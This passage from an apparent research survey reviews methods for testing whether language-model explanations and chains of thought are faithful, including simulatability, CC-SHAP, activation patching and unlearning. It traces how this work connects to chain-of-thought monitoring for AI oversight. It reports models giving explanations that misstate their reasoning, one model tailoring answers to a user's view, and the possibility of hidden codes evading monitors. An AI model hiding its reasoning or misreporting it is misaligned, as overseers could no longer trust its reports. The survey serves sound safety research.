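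Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly from real records, such as two heart patients who differ in one or two features. They measured how much of the possible improvement in an observer's accuracy at predicting a model's answers came from seeing its explanations. For example, an increase from 70% to 80% is 10 of a possible 30 points, a gain of 33%. Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 37%.

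But for 5–15% of explanations, all five observer models made the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also found that explanations helped both people and language models predict a model's answers on StrategyQA. Accuracy rose by about 30 points for a weaker observer model and 15 for a stronger one. Observers could decline to guess, so some of the gain may come from guessing more often. Chains of thought again did no better than explanations written after the answer.

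### Whose explanation is it?

An explanation might help an observer predict a model simply because it is a sensible argument for the answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer.

| Family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from borrowed explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
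| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations consistently helped the observer more than explanations from other models did, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the advantage was small. About nine-tenths of the gain remained when the explanation came from a model without access to how the first one reached its answer, so most of the benefit to the observer doesn't depend on the explanation reporting the first model's own process.

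Information from inside a model doesn't necessarily help an observer either. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and tested what caused it. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated a function's range in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

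Another model then had to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Three tools that read the first model's activations did not improve the predictions. Their output usually described both the behaviour and the feature that the edit changed, but almost never a causal link between them.

### Training models to be predictable

If explanations can help observers, developers could reward models for writing helpful ones. Hase and colleagues tried this in 2020 and also penalized leakage. One system's leakage on CommonsenseQA fell from about 86% to 75%, but only one of four changes in the adjusted score was statistically significant.

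In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) returned to the idea with much larger models. They rewarded chains of thought that let an observer model predict the answer to a changed version of the question. In one setting, the original prompt contained a biasing cue that the changed version left out, so the chain of thought had to show whether the cue had changed the model's answer.

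Training improved the observer's score for detecting the influence of cues by about 35 points. On SNLI, the observer caught 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. After training, one model gave its own view of a moral question and then wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's view.

The improvement was only about 2 points when the observer had to predict answers to ordinary related questions. On two of the four datasets, it came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from better chains of thought. Training on cues that favour an answer also helped little with cues against one, raising the detection score only from 53% to 57%. This suggests the models learned to report certain kinds of influence rather than to describe their reasoning in general.

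### Passing one model's reasoning to another

Other researchers give one model's chain of thought to a second model and ask it to solve the same problem. This tests whether the reasoning helps the second model, not whether it helps an observer predict the first. It also brings back the leakage problem, because a chain of thought often states its answer.

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, tried to keep explanations from giving away the answer by having OpenAI's o4-mini delete sentences that stated it. They tested five reasoning models on 100 medical calculations. The models agreed 25% of the time without a shared chain of thought and 66% of the time with one, though some of the answers they agreed on were wrong.

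Deleting the stated answers lowered accuracy most for the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. With chains from GPT-OSS-20B, it answered 39% of questions correctly when the chains were complete, 26% after the deletions, and 10% when it was given no chain. Average accuracy across all five models fell only from 41% to 39% with these chains. The remaining text evidently still helped, but the control is incomplete because a model can sometimes work out the deleted answer. If a chain adds two numbers to get a patient's score, for example, a model can easily add them itself after the total is deleted.

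In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) left the answers in the reasoning chains and recorded when they first appeared. They divided each chain into ten parts and gave weaker models progressively more of it. In one condition the weaker model had to answer immediately, and in the other it could continue reasoning first.

On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, when the weaker models had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came at or after the point where the chain stated the answer, so they were mostly copying it. When they could continue reasoning, 88.1% of their first correct answers came before that point.

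Some of those early successes were on problems the weaker models could have solved alone. Cheng and colleagues therefore examined 494 cases where the weaker model had failed without help but succeeded with a partial chain that did not yet include the answer. The partial chain provided a useful approach in about half of these cases and intermediate results in most of the others. These cases are better evidence that reasoning can transfer than successes with a complete chain.

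On the other tasks, it was harder to separate answer leakage from other help. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, 64.4% of first correct answers came before the chain stated the answer, even when the models had to answer immediately, but the models often knew enough to answer anyway. On logic puzzles with many-part solutions, 40.1% of first correct answers came before the complete solution appeared, but the chain had given an average of 82.8% of the parts by the time of a first correct answer.

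Even perfect control of leakage wouldn't show that the reasoning was faithful to the first model. Suppose a model has memorised the answer to an AIME problem and writes out a textbook solution. The solution would help other models just as much as if the first model had used it. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg warned in 2020 against judging faithfulness by how well users perform. In the two transfer studies, Pal and colleagues say they are studying a property other than faithfulness, and Cheng and colleagues warn against treating successful transfer as evidence of a faithful explanation.

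Predicting answers to related questions is a better test of faithfulness, because the observer has to anticipate what a particular model will do, including its mistakes. But the test can't distinguish a true account from a plausible invented one when both lead to the same predictions. They are more likely to lead to different predictions when a model's behaviour departs from the principles it would cite to justify it, as GPT-5.2's did in the dilemma about the car. Across the 18 models Mayne and colleagues tested, explanations gave observers an average gain of 42.8% on diabetes cases but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas.

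## Do an answer and its explanation share a computation?

An explanation can help observers predict a model's output even if separate processes produced the answer and the explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues worried about this in self-rationalizing models, which they preferred to pipelines for commonsense questions and inference. A large network trained to answer questions and imitate human explanations might learn these as two unrelated skills. It could choose "have fun" for the hamburger question by one process, then write that a hamburger with friends indicates a good time because people tend to write such explanations.

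"Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales" (Wiegreffe et al., 2021) tested whether answers and explanations from T5 models share a computation by checking whether they fail together and whether they depend on the same input words.

### Failing together

T5 represents each input word as a list of numbers. In the *robustness equivalence* test, Wiegreffe and colleagues added random noise to these numbers and gradually increased its variance. If the answer and explanation are closely connected inside the model, both should withstand weak noise and start to fail at about the same noise level. If one fails at a level where the other doesn't, the connection can't be strong.

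They measured the answers by their accuracy, and the explanations by how much they helped other T5 models find the right answer:

explanation quality = accuracy with question and explanation − accuracy with question alone

On the first version of CoS-E, the answers and the explanations both broke down between variances of 15 and 20. For the hamburger question, the model still answered "have fun" at 15 and gave a sensible explanation. At 20, it answered with fragments of the question and gave the explanation "a hamburger is a hamburger". The results for e-SNLI and the other version of CoS-E were similar.

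This is weaker evidence of a shared computation than it seems. At a variance of 20 the model could hardly write a sentence, and noise that strong would probably disrupt both answering and explaining even if they shared no computation. Running the same test on two separate models, one that answers and one that explains, would show how much agreement noise alone produces.

### Depending on the same words

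The *feature importance agreement* test uses gradients to estimate how much each input word matters. T5 writes its answer and explanation as one text, so the total splits into two parts:

importance of a word = importance for the answer + importance for the explanation

Wiegreffe and colleagues masked the 10%, 20% or 30% of words that mattered most for either the answer or the explanation, retrained the model as in remove-and-retrain, and measured the effect on the other output. On all three datasets, masking the words that mattered for the answer damaged explanations more than masking random words did. Masking the words that mattered for the explanation also lowered answer accuracy more than random masking did, though less than masking the words that mattered for the answer.

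The T5 models therefore passed both tests. Wiegreffe and colleagues called passing them a necessary sanity check, but said that such an association between answer and explanation is not sufficient for faithfulness. They were right to be cautious, because any good answer to the hamburger question and any sensible explanation of it will depend on "hamburger" and "friends", even if the model uses two unrelated skills to produce them.

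Parcalabescu and Frank were surprised that the models passed, and suggested that the thresholds were too loose. A model could pass the important-words test if masking in just one direction did notably more damage than random masking.

### How much do the important words overlap?

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, puts a number on the overlap and needs no retraining. It uses Shapley values, which estimate a word's contribution by adding it to many different selections of the other input words and averaging the change in the output's probability. If φⱼ is the Shapley value of word j, its share of the total influence is:

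share of word j = φⱼ / (sum of all the Shapley values, ignoring their signs)

For an explanation, the shares are averages over all its tokens. The score then compares the two sets of shares:

CC-SHAP = 1 − cosine distance between the shares for the answer and the shares for the explanation

Suppose the words "hamburger", "friends" and "eating" have shares of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 for the answer. CC-SHAP is 0.98 if their shares for the explanation are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, but 0.28 if those shares are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The lowest possible score is −1.

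Real scores were much lower than in this example. For explanations written after the answer on e-SNLI, the averages for 11 language models ranged from −0.11 to 0.18. Chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral scored higher than the base versions, and model size made no clear difference. These results are consistent with the T5 results, since a small overlap can still be larger than chance. Unlike the newer models, the T5 models had also been trained on human explanations for these tasks.

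A low CC-SHAP score doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful, because CC-SHAP averages over all of the explanation's tokens. One token may name the deciding word while the other 20 supply grammar and background.

Shapley values take a lot of computation, so Parcalabescu and Frank used only 100 examples per task. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, extended the comparison to more than 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations from two Llama models. They scored words with methods that needed less computation and sampled five explanations for each answer. They compared the words' importance using rank correlation as well as cosine similarity. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B on the commonsense questions in ECQA.

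| How the researchers scored words | Average cosine similarity | Rank correlation, worst of five | Rank correlation, average | Rank correlation, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

Admoni and colleagues prefer rank correlation because it separates the five explanations more clearly. In one case, a smaller Llama model answered "windy" to a question about sails. The highest-scoring explanation said that wind fills sails, while the lowest-scoring one focused on calm seas. But a wider spread doesn't show that the ranking is right. The scores also depend heavily on the scoring method, since the worst explanations under integrated gradients scored higher than the best under LIME.

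Admoni and colleagues then trained the models to prefer explanations with high rank correlations. The correlations rose, even on other datasets, and accuracy did not fall. However, training with one method of scoring words did not raise the correlations measured with the other. Admoni and colleagues conclude that the two methods capture different kinds of relevance. Alternatively, the models may have learned to raise one particular measure without their explanations coming any closer to how they answer.

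*Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024) gives more direct signs that answering and explaining are separate skills. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues asked models to list the input words that mattered most. In one example, where "five children" contradicted "ten children", people had marked "five" and "ten", but Llama 3 8B listed "children" and "playing".

Further training on e-SNLI made Llama 3 a better classifier. Agreement with human highlights rose from 45% to 49% for its gradient-based word scores but fell from 43% to 30% for the words the model itself listed. The training had changed how the model classified without a matching change in how it explained itself. On a fact-checking dataset, both kinds of agreement rose. Agreement with people also measures plausibility, but when Fayyaz and colleagues masked the chosen words, they found the models' own lists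 less faithful than the gradient-based ones.

### Changes in probability

Unlike CC-SHAP, the insertion test takes the content of an explanation into account. Siegel and colleagues refined the test by correlating how far an inserted word shifts the model's probabilities with whether the explanation mentions that word. They used probabilities because a word can have a large effect without changing the answer. With two labels, a word that moves a label from 1% to 49% leaves the answer unchanged, although its effect is 24 times as large as that of a word that changes the answer by moving the label from 49% to 51%.

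In one example, the premise describes people in a carriage pulled by four horses, and the hypothesis is that the horses are scrawny. When the researchers inserted "joyous" before "horses", Llama 2 70B's probabilities shifted by 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its new explanation was "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny." The argument is poor, since a joyous horse can be scrawny, but the explanation includes a word that influenced the answer, so it rightly gets credit on the test, though a human rater might mark it down.

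The test also allows a comparison between the two orders, answer first and explanation first.

| Model | e-SNLI, answer first | e-SNLI, explanation first | ComVE, answer first | ComVE, explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.245 | 0.141 | 0.040 | 0.125 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.227 | 0.189 | 0.036 | 0.201 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.411 | 0.304 | 0.172 | 0.238 |

Correlations were higher on e-SNLI at every size when the model answered first, and on ComVE when it explained first. Siegel and colleagues distinguish "explanatory" faithfulness, which this test measures, from "causal" faithfulness, which requires the answer to depend on the explanation. The results suggest that writing the explanation first, which causal faithfulness requires, doesn't reliably improve explanatory faithfulness.

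Even a high correlation would not rule out that answering and explaining are separate skills. An unusual word such as "joyous" may affect both the label the model picks and the explanation it writes, even if the explanation doesn't describe how the model picked the label.

### Testing the tests

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* tests whether such measures score a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one when the experimenter knows which is which. The researchers gave two copies of a model different false facts, for instance that Rihanna is a researcher and that she is a lawyer. When asked whether she is a singer, both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. "Rihanna is a researcher" is then a faithful explanation for the copy that was given that fact and an unfaithful one for the other.

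On these fact-checking questions, CC-SHAP was right 54–60% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. Its accuracy depended on the model and on whether the explanation came before or after the answer. No measure beat chance on every task and model. On one task, which used analogies about capital cities, the models often did not adopt the false facts, so its results are weak evidence about the measures.

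The study also reports that measures based on probabilities do far better than those that record only whether the answer changed. For one model on the fact-checking questions, the truncation test was right 3.0% of the time in its usual form and 75.2% with probabilities. The 3.0% is far below chance because ties count as failures, and two explanations usually tie when each can only pass or fail. Probabilities break the ties, so part of the improvement is automatic. For another model, the test was right only 41.6% of the time even with probabilities.

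### Making the model forget a step

Erasure tests could not remove a free-text step such as "implies using hands" from the input. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) removed such steps from the model's parameters instead.

On one view, tests that edit the chain of thought measure only *contextual faithfulness*, which is whether the answer depends on the text. They don't measure *parametric faithfulness*, which is whether the written reasoning matches what the model has stored in its parameters and uses when it answers.

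Suppose a model calls "Messi shot a free throw" implausible and writes that free throws belong to basketball. The procedure has four stages:

1. Divide the chain of thought into sentences.
2. Train a copy of the model to make the content words of one sentence less likely, while keeping its other outputs close to the original.
3. Ask the copy the question directly, without a chain of thought.
4. Start again from the original model for the next sentence.

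If forgetting any one sentence changes the answer, the chain counts as faithful. For individual steps, the score is the fall in the probability of the original answer:

score of a step = probability before forgetting − probability after forgetting

If the probability of "implausible" falls from 0.90 to 0.35 when the model forgets the sentence about basketball, that sentence scores 0.55.

The researchers checked that altering the models had limited side effects. On average, the altered copies gave the same answers as before to at least 94.8% of other questions from the same dataset, and their MMLU scores barely changed. Across four models and four datasets, 22–71% of chains counted as faithful. The share was higher than under the corruption test in 12 of the 16 model-dataset combinations.

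Tutek and colleagues treat these figures as a lower bound. An answer may stay the same because the chain was unfaithful, but also because the forgetting failed or the model had another way to reach the answer.

The figures may also be too high. A sensible explanation cites facts that any competent solver needs, whether or not it came from the computation that produced the answer. If a model were made to forget a fact taken from another model's explanation, such as that free throws belong to basketball, its answer might change just as often. Repeating the experiment with chains written by other models would show how much of the effect is specific to the model's own explanation.

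The more thoroughly retraining removed a step from models, the more often their answers changed, with a correlation of 0.935. Tutek and colleagues take this as a sign that the chains are generally faithful, but stronger retraining would also do more unrelated damage, which could change answers too. The checks on other questions make this explanation less likely but don't rule it out, since the damage could be concentrated on the question being tested.

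Participants rated how well each step supported the answer, and their ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with the steps' scores.

The test also works only when the model gives the same answer with and without its chain of thought. Zaman and Srivastava repeat this restriction when they apply the test to chains that omit a cue. The restriction excludes questions the model gets right only by writing out its reasoning, which is where METR found chains most informative.

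### Copying activations between runs

Unlike forgetting, *activation patching* leaves the model's parameters unchanged and alters its activations during a single run. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) used it to compare answers and explanations at every layer and every word.

They first run the model on the original question, then on a version in which a few replaced words should lead to a different answer, such as "red curtains" for "blue curtains". They repeat the altered run, each time copying in the activations for one word at one layer from the original run. If this makes the original output more likely again, those activations helped to produce it:

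effect = probability with the copied activations − probability in the altered run

Doing this for every word and layer gives one map of effects for the answer and another for the explanation. The score, called Causal Faithfulness, is the cosine similarity of the two maps. The table compares this score with CC-SHAP for six versions of Google's Gemma 2.

| Model | CoS-E, patching | CoS-E, CC-SHAP | ComVE, patching | ComVE, CC-SHAP |
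|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, base | 0.13 | 0.62 | −0.06 | 0.82 |
| 2B, chat | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| 9B, base | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| 9B, chat | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| 27B, base | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| 27B, chat | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

Chat models scored higher than base models of the same size in every pair by patching, and in four of six pairs by CC-SHAP. On ComVE, the smallest base model has no overlap by one measure and a large overlap by the other, so at least one of the measures is a poor indicator of whether the computations match.

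Yeo and colleagues blame CC-SHAP, because Shapley values depend on texts with random words missing, which are unlike the training data. As evidence, they show that patching nearly always ranks the replaced words as more important than the rest, while Shapley values often don't. This test favours patching in the same way that deletion tests favoured LIME. Patching starts by replacing those same words, so it is almost certain to find them important.

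The researchers also have to decide which words to replace, and for e-SNLI and CoS-E they used words that people had highlighted. The method therefore measures how information from those words flows through the model and could miss a shortcut that depends on other words.

Patching shows which layers matter as well as which words. In all six models tested on CoS-E, answers and explanations were more similar in the words they depended on than in the layers. This would be expected if a model used the same evidence for both but processed it differently, a distinction the T5 tests could not make. It is less clear how similar the maps should be. A model that writes an explanation after answering might accurately report a result it has already computed, without repeating the computation in the same layers. Treating similar maps as a sign of similar reasoning is an assumption, much like the ones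 Jacovi and Goldberg identified in 2020.

### Translating activations into words

Patching produces maps of numbers, but Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tried to describe a model's internal states in words in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. They used a *Jacobian lens*, which translates the activations at each layer into words from the model's vocabulary by estimating how those activations affect what the model is likely to write later.

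They began with pairs of chains of thought for the same question, one labelled faithful and the other unfaithful. For each layer and each fifth of the chain, they averaged the difference in activations between the two and found the five words that best matched that average. Words on the faithful side included "text", "provided" and "assess". A simple classifier then labelled new chains as faithful or unfaithful, based on how strongly their activations matched such words and how the matches changed across layers and along the chain.

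The classifier's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful chains, averaged 0.749 over five datasets with Qwen3-4B and 0.737 with Llama 3.1 8B. Guessing would score 0.5, and the best competing methods scored 0.655 and 0.644. The classifier kept 88–90% of its performance when applied to another dataset without retraining.

But the method mostly examines the computation of a model that did not write the chain. Wang and colleagues fed finished chains to Qwen3 or Llama, and other models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had written most of them. The activations show how a model processes a chain when reading it, which can differ from how another model produced it.

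The labels have a similar limitation, because they depend heavily on the text of the chains. Four of the datasets come from FaithCoT-Bench, where experts judged the chains by reading them. In the fifth, a chain that follows a misleading hint is labeled faithful if it acknowledges the hint. A model's activations will reflect the text it reads, so the classifier may be responding to that text rather than detecting hidden computation. A better test would apply the classifier to a model as it writes its own chains, with labels from experiments on that model.

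### Explanations learned from experiments

The original worry arose because T5 learned to write explanations from examples people had written. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) replaces those examples with the results of experiments on the model. The researchers ran activation patching on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, then trained both models to describe the results. Each model described its own results better than the other model did, and better than it had before training.

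This avoids Jacovi and Goldberg's objection that nobody can write correct explanations for a model to learn from, at least for questions that an experiment can settle. It also gives some evidence that a model's explanations can draw on information about itself that another model lacks. However, the explaining model received the activations as part of its input, and it may simply be better at interpreting its own activations than another model's. Predicting the effect of altering an activation is also a much narrower task than explaining why people eat hamburgers with friends.

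## How much did chain-of-thought researchers take from earlier work?

Many tests of chains of thought resemble experiments from before 2022. The later researchers may have borrowed the idea, they may have arrived at it on their own, or the resemblance may be visible only in hindsight, and each possibility leaves different evidence.

Researchers who borrow an idea usually cite it and say what they changed. Siegel and colleagues describe the insertion test of Atanasova and colleagues, list two drawbacks, and build a new score to fix them. Parcalabescu and Frank's CC-SHAP measures whether an answer and its explanation depend on the same input words, and they say the reasoning behind it is similar to that of Wiegreffe and colleagues.

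Independent rediscovery is harder to establish. The experiments should match in their details, the later paper shouldn't cite the earlier one, and ideally there should be some record of where the later researchers got the idea. The corruption test is a good candidate because Rajani and colleagues had tried misleading explanations on their model in 2019, and Lanham and colleagues don't cite that work.

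Other resemblances are visible only in hindsight. The truncation test resembles ERASER's deletion of highlighted words, but anyone could think of cutting a chain of thought short without having heard of ERASER. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, also draws a connection in hindsight, suggesting that the methods of Lanham and colleagues and of Hase and Potts can be seen as forms of self-consistency.

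Comparing old and new work also helps to judge claims of novelty. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* calls its score unique because the score divides faithfulness into necessity and sufficiency and needs only a model's ordinary outputs. ERASER made nearly the same division in 2019 with its comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores. Those scores needed the model's probabilities, though, so using only ordinary outputs may still be an advance.

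### What the reference lists contain

Lanham and colleagues' 2023 paper cites just over 40 works, only two of them from the earlier research on explanations in language processing. It takes its definition of faithfulness from Jacovi and Goldberg, and it cites Ling and colleagues as the source of the AQuA algebra problems. It doesn't mention Ling and colleagues' own argument about faithfulness.

The table compares this reference list with those of three other studies of explanations from large language models.

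| Earlier work | Lanham and colleagues, 2023 | Chen and colleagues, 2023 | Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023 | Siegel and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020 (definition of faithfulness) | cited | cited | cited | cited |
| Camburu and colleagues, 2018 (e-SNLI) | – | cited | cited | cited |
| Rajani and colleagues, 2019 (CoS-E) | – | – | cited | cited |
| DeYoung and colleagues, 2019 (ERASER) | – | – | – | cited |
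| Camburu and colleagues, 2019 (contradictory explanations) | – | – | – | – |
| Hase and colleagues, 2020 (label leakage) | – | cited | – | – |
| Kumar and Talukdar, 2020 (hidden answers) | – | cited | – | – |
| Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2020 (shared computation) | – | cited | cited | cited |

All four papers cite the definition, but they cite different experiments. Chen and colleagues, who asked whether explanations help people predict a model's answers, cite the earlier work on that question, including the study of label leakage. Only Siegel and colleagues, who alter the input, cite ERASER, which also altered it. Researchers seem to have looked for earlier work that used the same kind of test as their own.

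A missing citation doesn't prove that researchers were unaware of the work. Camburu co-wrote the paper by Siegel and colleagues, which doesn't cite her own 2019 attack. Samuel Bowman, who led the creation of SNLI, co-wrote the study by Lanham and colleagues. He almost certainly knew that another group had added explanations to his dataset. He and his co-authors may have considered such explanations a different subject, since models learned to produce them by imitating sentences that people had written.

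A citation also doesn't prove that anyone read the work closely. For the meaning of faithfulness, both Chen and colleagues and Parcalabescu and Frank cite a 1985 volume on Harvey Friedman's research on the foundations of mathematics, an unlikely source for a definition of faithful explanations of machine learning. The two groups probably didn't find it separately and may have copied the reference from a common source, possibly the survey by Lyu and colleagues, which both papers also cite.

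Some papers from 2026 still draw on the earlier research. Hase and Potts cite the 2020 work on leakage, as does *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), which also cites Lei and colleagues' system for selecting words from beer reviews. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* cites Jacovi and Goldberg alongside the 2023 tests. In *Lie to Me*, however, Young begins his account of earlier faithfulness research with two 2023 studies, by Turpin and colleagues and by Lanham and colleagues, so readers could easily conclude that the subject began with chains of thought.

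### From trained explanations to prompted ones

Some researchers moved gradually from the old methods to the new ones. In November 2021, two months before chain-of-thought prompting, Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, tried to get explanations from models with very few human examples, whereas earlier self-rationalizing models had needed many. Their benchmark combined e-SNLI with two commonsense datasets and one of offensive posts, and allowed 48 training examples per task.

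They trained versions of T5 with up to 2.8 billion parameters on these examples. They also tested GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, with 28 to 45 examples in its prompt and no further training. People rated explanations of correct answers from 0 to 100. GPT-3's explanations averaged 50.6, the largest T5 model's 43.4, and human explanations 76.3. The model with better explanations wasn't always more accurate. On the commonsense task ComVE, GPT-3's explanations scored 42.2 and T5's 33.4, but GPT-3 was right 74% of the time and T5 89%.

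These ratings measure plausibility. Marasović and colleagues suggest that such explanations are "arguably more faithful" than ones added afterwards because they are intrinsic to the model, but they didn't test this. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned against accepting such arguments untested. *ZARA* (Chen, Yen and colleagues, 2023) continued on the same benchmark with small models. It also favoured plausibility, using a language-inference model to select pairs of answers and explanations for further training.

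*The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, May 2022) is the closest link between the two periods. Ye and Durrett applied the earlier comparison between explain-then-predict and predict-then-explain to prompted language models, and classed chain-of-thought prompting as explain-then-predict. They tested four models on 250 examples from each of three datasets. One was e-SNLI, and another consisted of artificial puzzles with questions such as "Who hangs out with a student?", which the model had to answer by combining two of the statements provided.

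| Model | Puzzles, no explanation | Puzzles, explanation first | Puzzles, answer first | e-SNLI, no explanation | e-SNLI, explanation first | e-SNLI, answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 40.5% | 29.6% | 40.2% | 44.0% | 39.3% | 43.4% |
| GPT-3 | 49.5% | 47.1% | 51.3% | 43.3% | 40.4% | 48.7% |
| InstructGPT | 54.8% | 58.5% | 53.6% | 56.8% | 41.8% | 59.4% |
| text-davinci-002 | 72.0% | 86.9% | 81.1% | 69.1% | 75.6% | 69.4% |

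On e-SNLI, explaining before answering lowered accuracy for three of the four models, as it had for Camburu and colleagues in 2018. Only InstructGPT's 15-point drop was much larger than the variation between prompts. The newest model, text-davinci-002, improved on both tasks. On the third dataset, which contains questions about several paragraphs, explaining first raised every model's accuracy by three to five points. Ye and Durrett suggest that the larger gains in the first chain-of-thought studies came from program-like tasks such as arithmetic.

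They then checked whether the explanations were *factual*, meaning they agreed with the text provided, and *consistent*, meaning the answer followed from them. In one inconsistent case, InstructGPT correctly gave George Atzerodt's birth year as 1835 and Andrew Johnson's as 1808, then answered that Atzerodt was older.

When InstructGPT answered the puzzles before explaining, 95.2% of its explanations were consistent with its answers, but only 51.6% were factual. It had apparently invented facts to support answers it had already given. When it explained first, 72.8% of its explanations were factual but only 64.8% were consistent, so about a third of its answers didn't follow from the explanations before them. This result, from more than a year before the truncation test, is evidence against assuming that reasons written first determine the answer.

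Neither factuality nor consistency amounts to faithfulness, and Ye and Durrett compare consistency to plausibility. But they found a practical use for factuality. If InstructGPT's explanation for its answer to a puzzle wasn't factual, they rejected that answer and tried the next most likely one, considering only the model's top five. This raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%.

None of the four papers in the citation table cites this study, though Chen and colleagues cite a different paper by Ye and Durrett.

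Earlier work also reached chain-of-thought researchers through Lyu and colleagues' survey, which first appeared in 2022. Parcalabescu and Frank didn't ask people to rate faithfulness, and they explain why by quoting the survey's versions of two of Jacovi and Goldberg's rules, which are not to rely on human judgement or on gold labels. The earlier work therefore affected the design of their experiment as well as their paper's introduction. Lanham and colleagues cite Faithful CoT, which Lyu also helped to develop, but not the survey.

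### Researchers who worked in both periods

Several researchers went on to study the same questions in larger models. Camburu co-wrote e-SNLI and the attack that finds contradictions, then worked on the insertion test in 2023 and its revision in 2024. Marasović helped test whether answers and explanations in T5 share a computation, and later co-wrote the critique that links a measure of unfaithfulness to accuracy. Hase worked on label leakage in 2020 and returned to simulatability in 2026 with Christopher Potts, a co-creator of SNLI.

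Yanda Chen led the 2023 study that asked GPT-4 about sandwiches in Casablanca and the 2025 study of whether reasoning models mention the hints they use. In the 2023 paper, Chen and colleagues thank Hase, Lyu and Ethan Perez for discussions and feedback. Perez was a senior author of the study by Lanham and colleagues, so the two research communities were in contact at the time.

The clearest borrowing can be traced through these careers. People who had already worked on simulatability and on tests that alter the input helped bring both to the study of large language models. The truncation test has no comparable history in the earlier research, and its main author came to the subject from AI safety.

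### A proposal to oversee reasoning

On 3 August 2022, Lanham published a forum post titled *Externalized reasoning oversight*. She proposed making language models think out loud and checking their reasoning before anyone acted on their answers. If the reasoning involved deceiving people or seeking power, an automated monitor could block the action and raise an alarm.

The proposal called for tests of whether written reasoning is authentic, models that pass those tests, and tools for overseeing the reasoning. Lanham admitted that "authentic" was still vague, but wanted it to cover whatever was needed to ensure that unacceptable reasoning couldn't go unnoticed. She pointed out that experimenters can edit a chain of thought as well as read it, so they can test whether it causes the answer.

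Earlier researchers mostly had a different reader in mind. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge has to decide whether to rely on a single prediction about a defendant. Lanham's proposal involves an overseer who has to decide whether the model itself is safe, when the model may be more capable than the overseer and may have goals that give it a reason to hide its reasoning. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes the general problem as supervising systems that could outperform us on most of the skills a task requires.

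Lanham and colleagues begin their 2023 paper with high-stakes uses such as medicine and cite Cynthia Rudin's argument for using interpretable models there instead of explaining opaque ones, so they don't present their work as a break with the older purpose. The connection with AI safety is clearer in their materials. They adapted their prompt from the scalable oversight paper and refer readers to Lanham's post for more on post-hoc reasoning.

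The 2023 paper's references also show where some of its tests came from. The experiment with dots extends one by Wei and colleagues. The paper cites a forum comment by the writer Gwern Branwen for the possibility that training could lead a model to hide information in its wording. Yu and colleagues had found hidden codes of this kind in trained systems in 2019, but the paper doesn't mention their finding.

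The corruption test may also have originated in a comment on the 2022 post. A reader suggested corrupting parts of a chain of thought to see what happened, and compared this to ROME, a study that traced where a language model stores facts by corrupting its internal representation of the input. Lanham may not have got the idea there, but the comment shows that someone could arrive at the test without knowing about the misleading explanations of 2019, which strengthens the case for independent rediscovery.

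By 2024, the two purposes appeared in the same paper. Siegel and colleagues open with the need to oversee advanced AI and cite Lanham's post for the idea of scanning explanations for bias, deception or power-seeking. They also cite Rudin on medicine and criminal justice. In 2025, Anthropic included chain-of-thought faithfulness in a list of safety problems it wanted more researchers to study.

### How the purpose affected the tests

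Someone deciding whether to accept a prediction needs to know what it was based on, which is the question behind ERASER. An overseer also needs to know whether important reasoning could happen outside the text. This helps explain why Lanham and colleagues tested for post-hoc reasoning, unwritten computation and hidden codes together, an approach they call "defense-in-depth".

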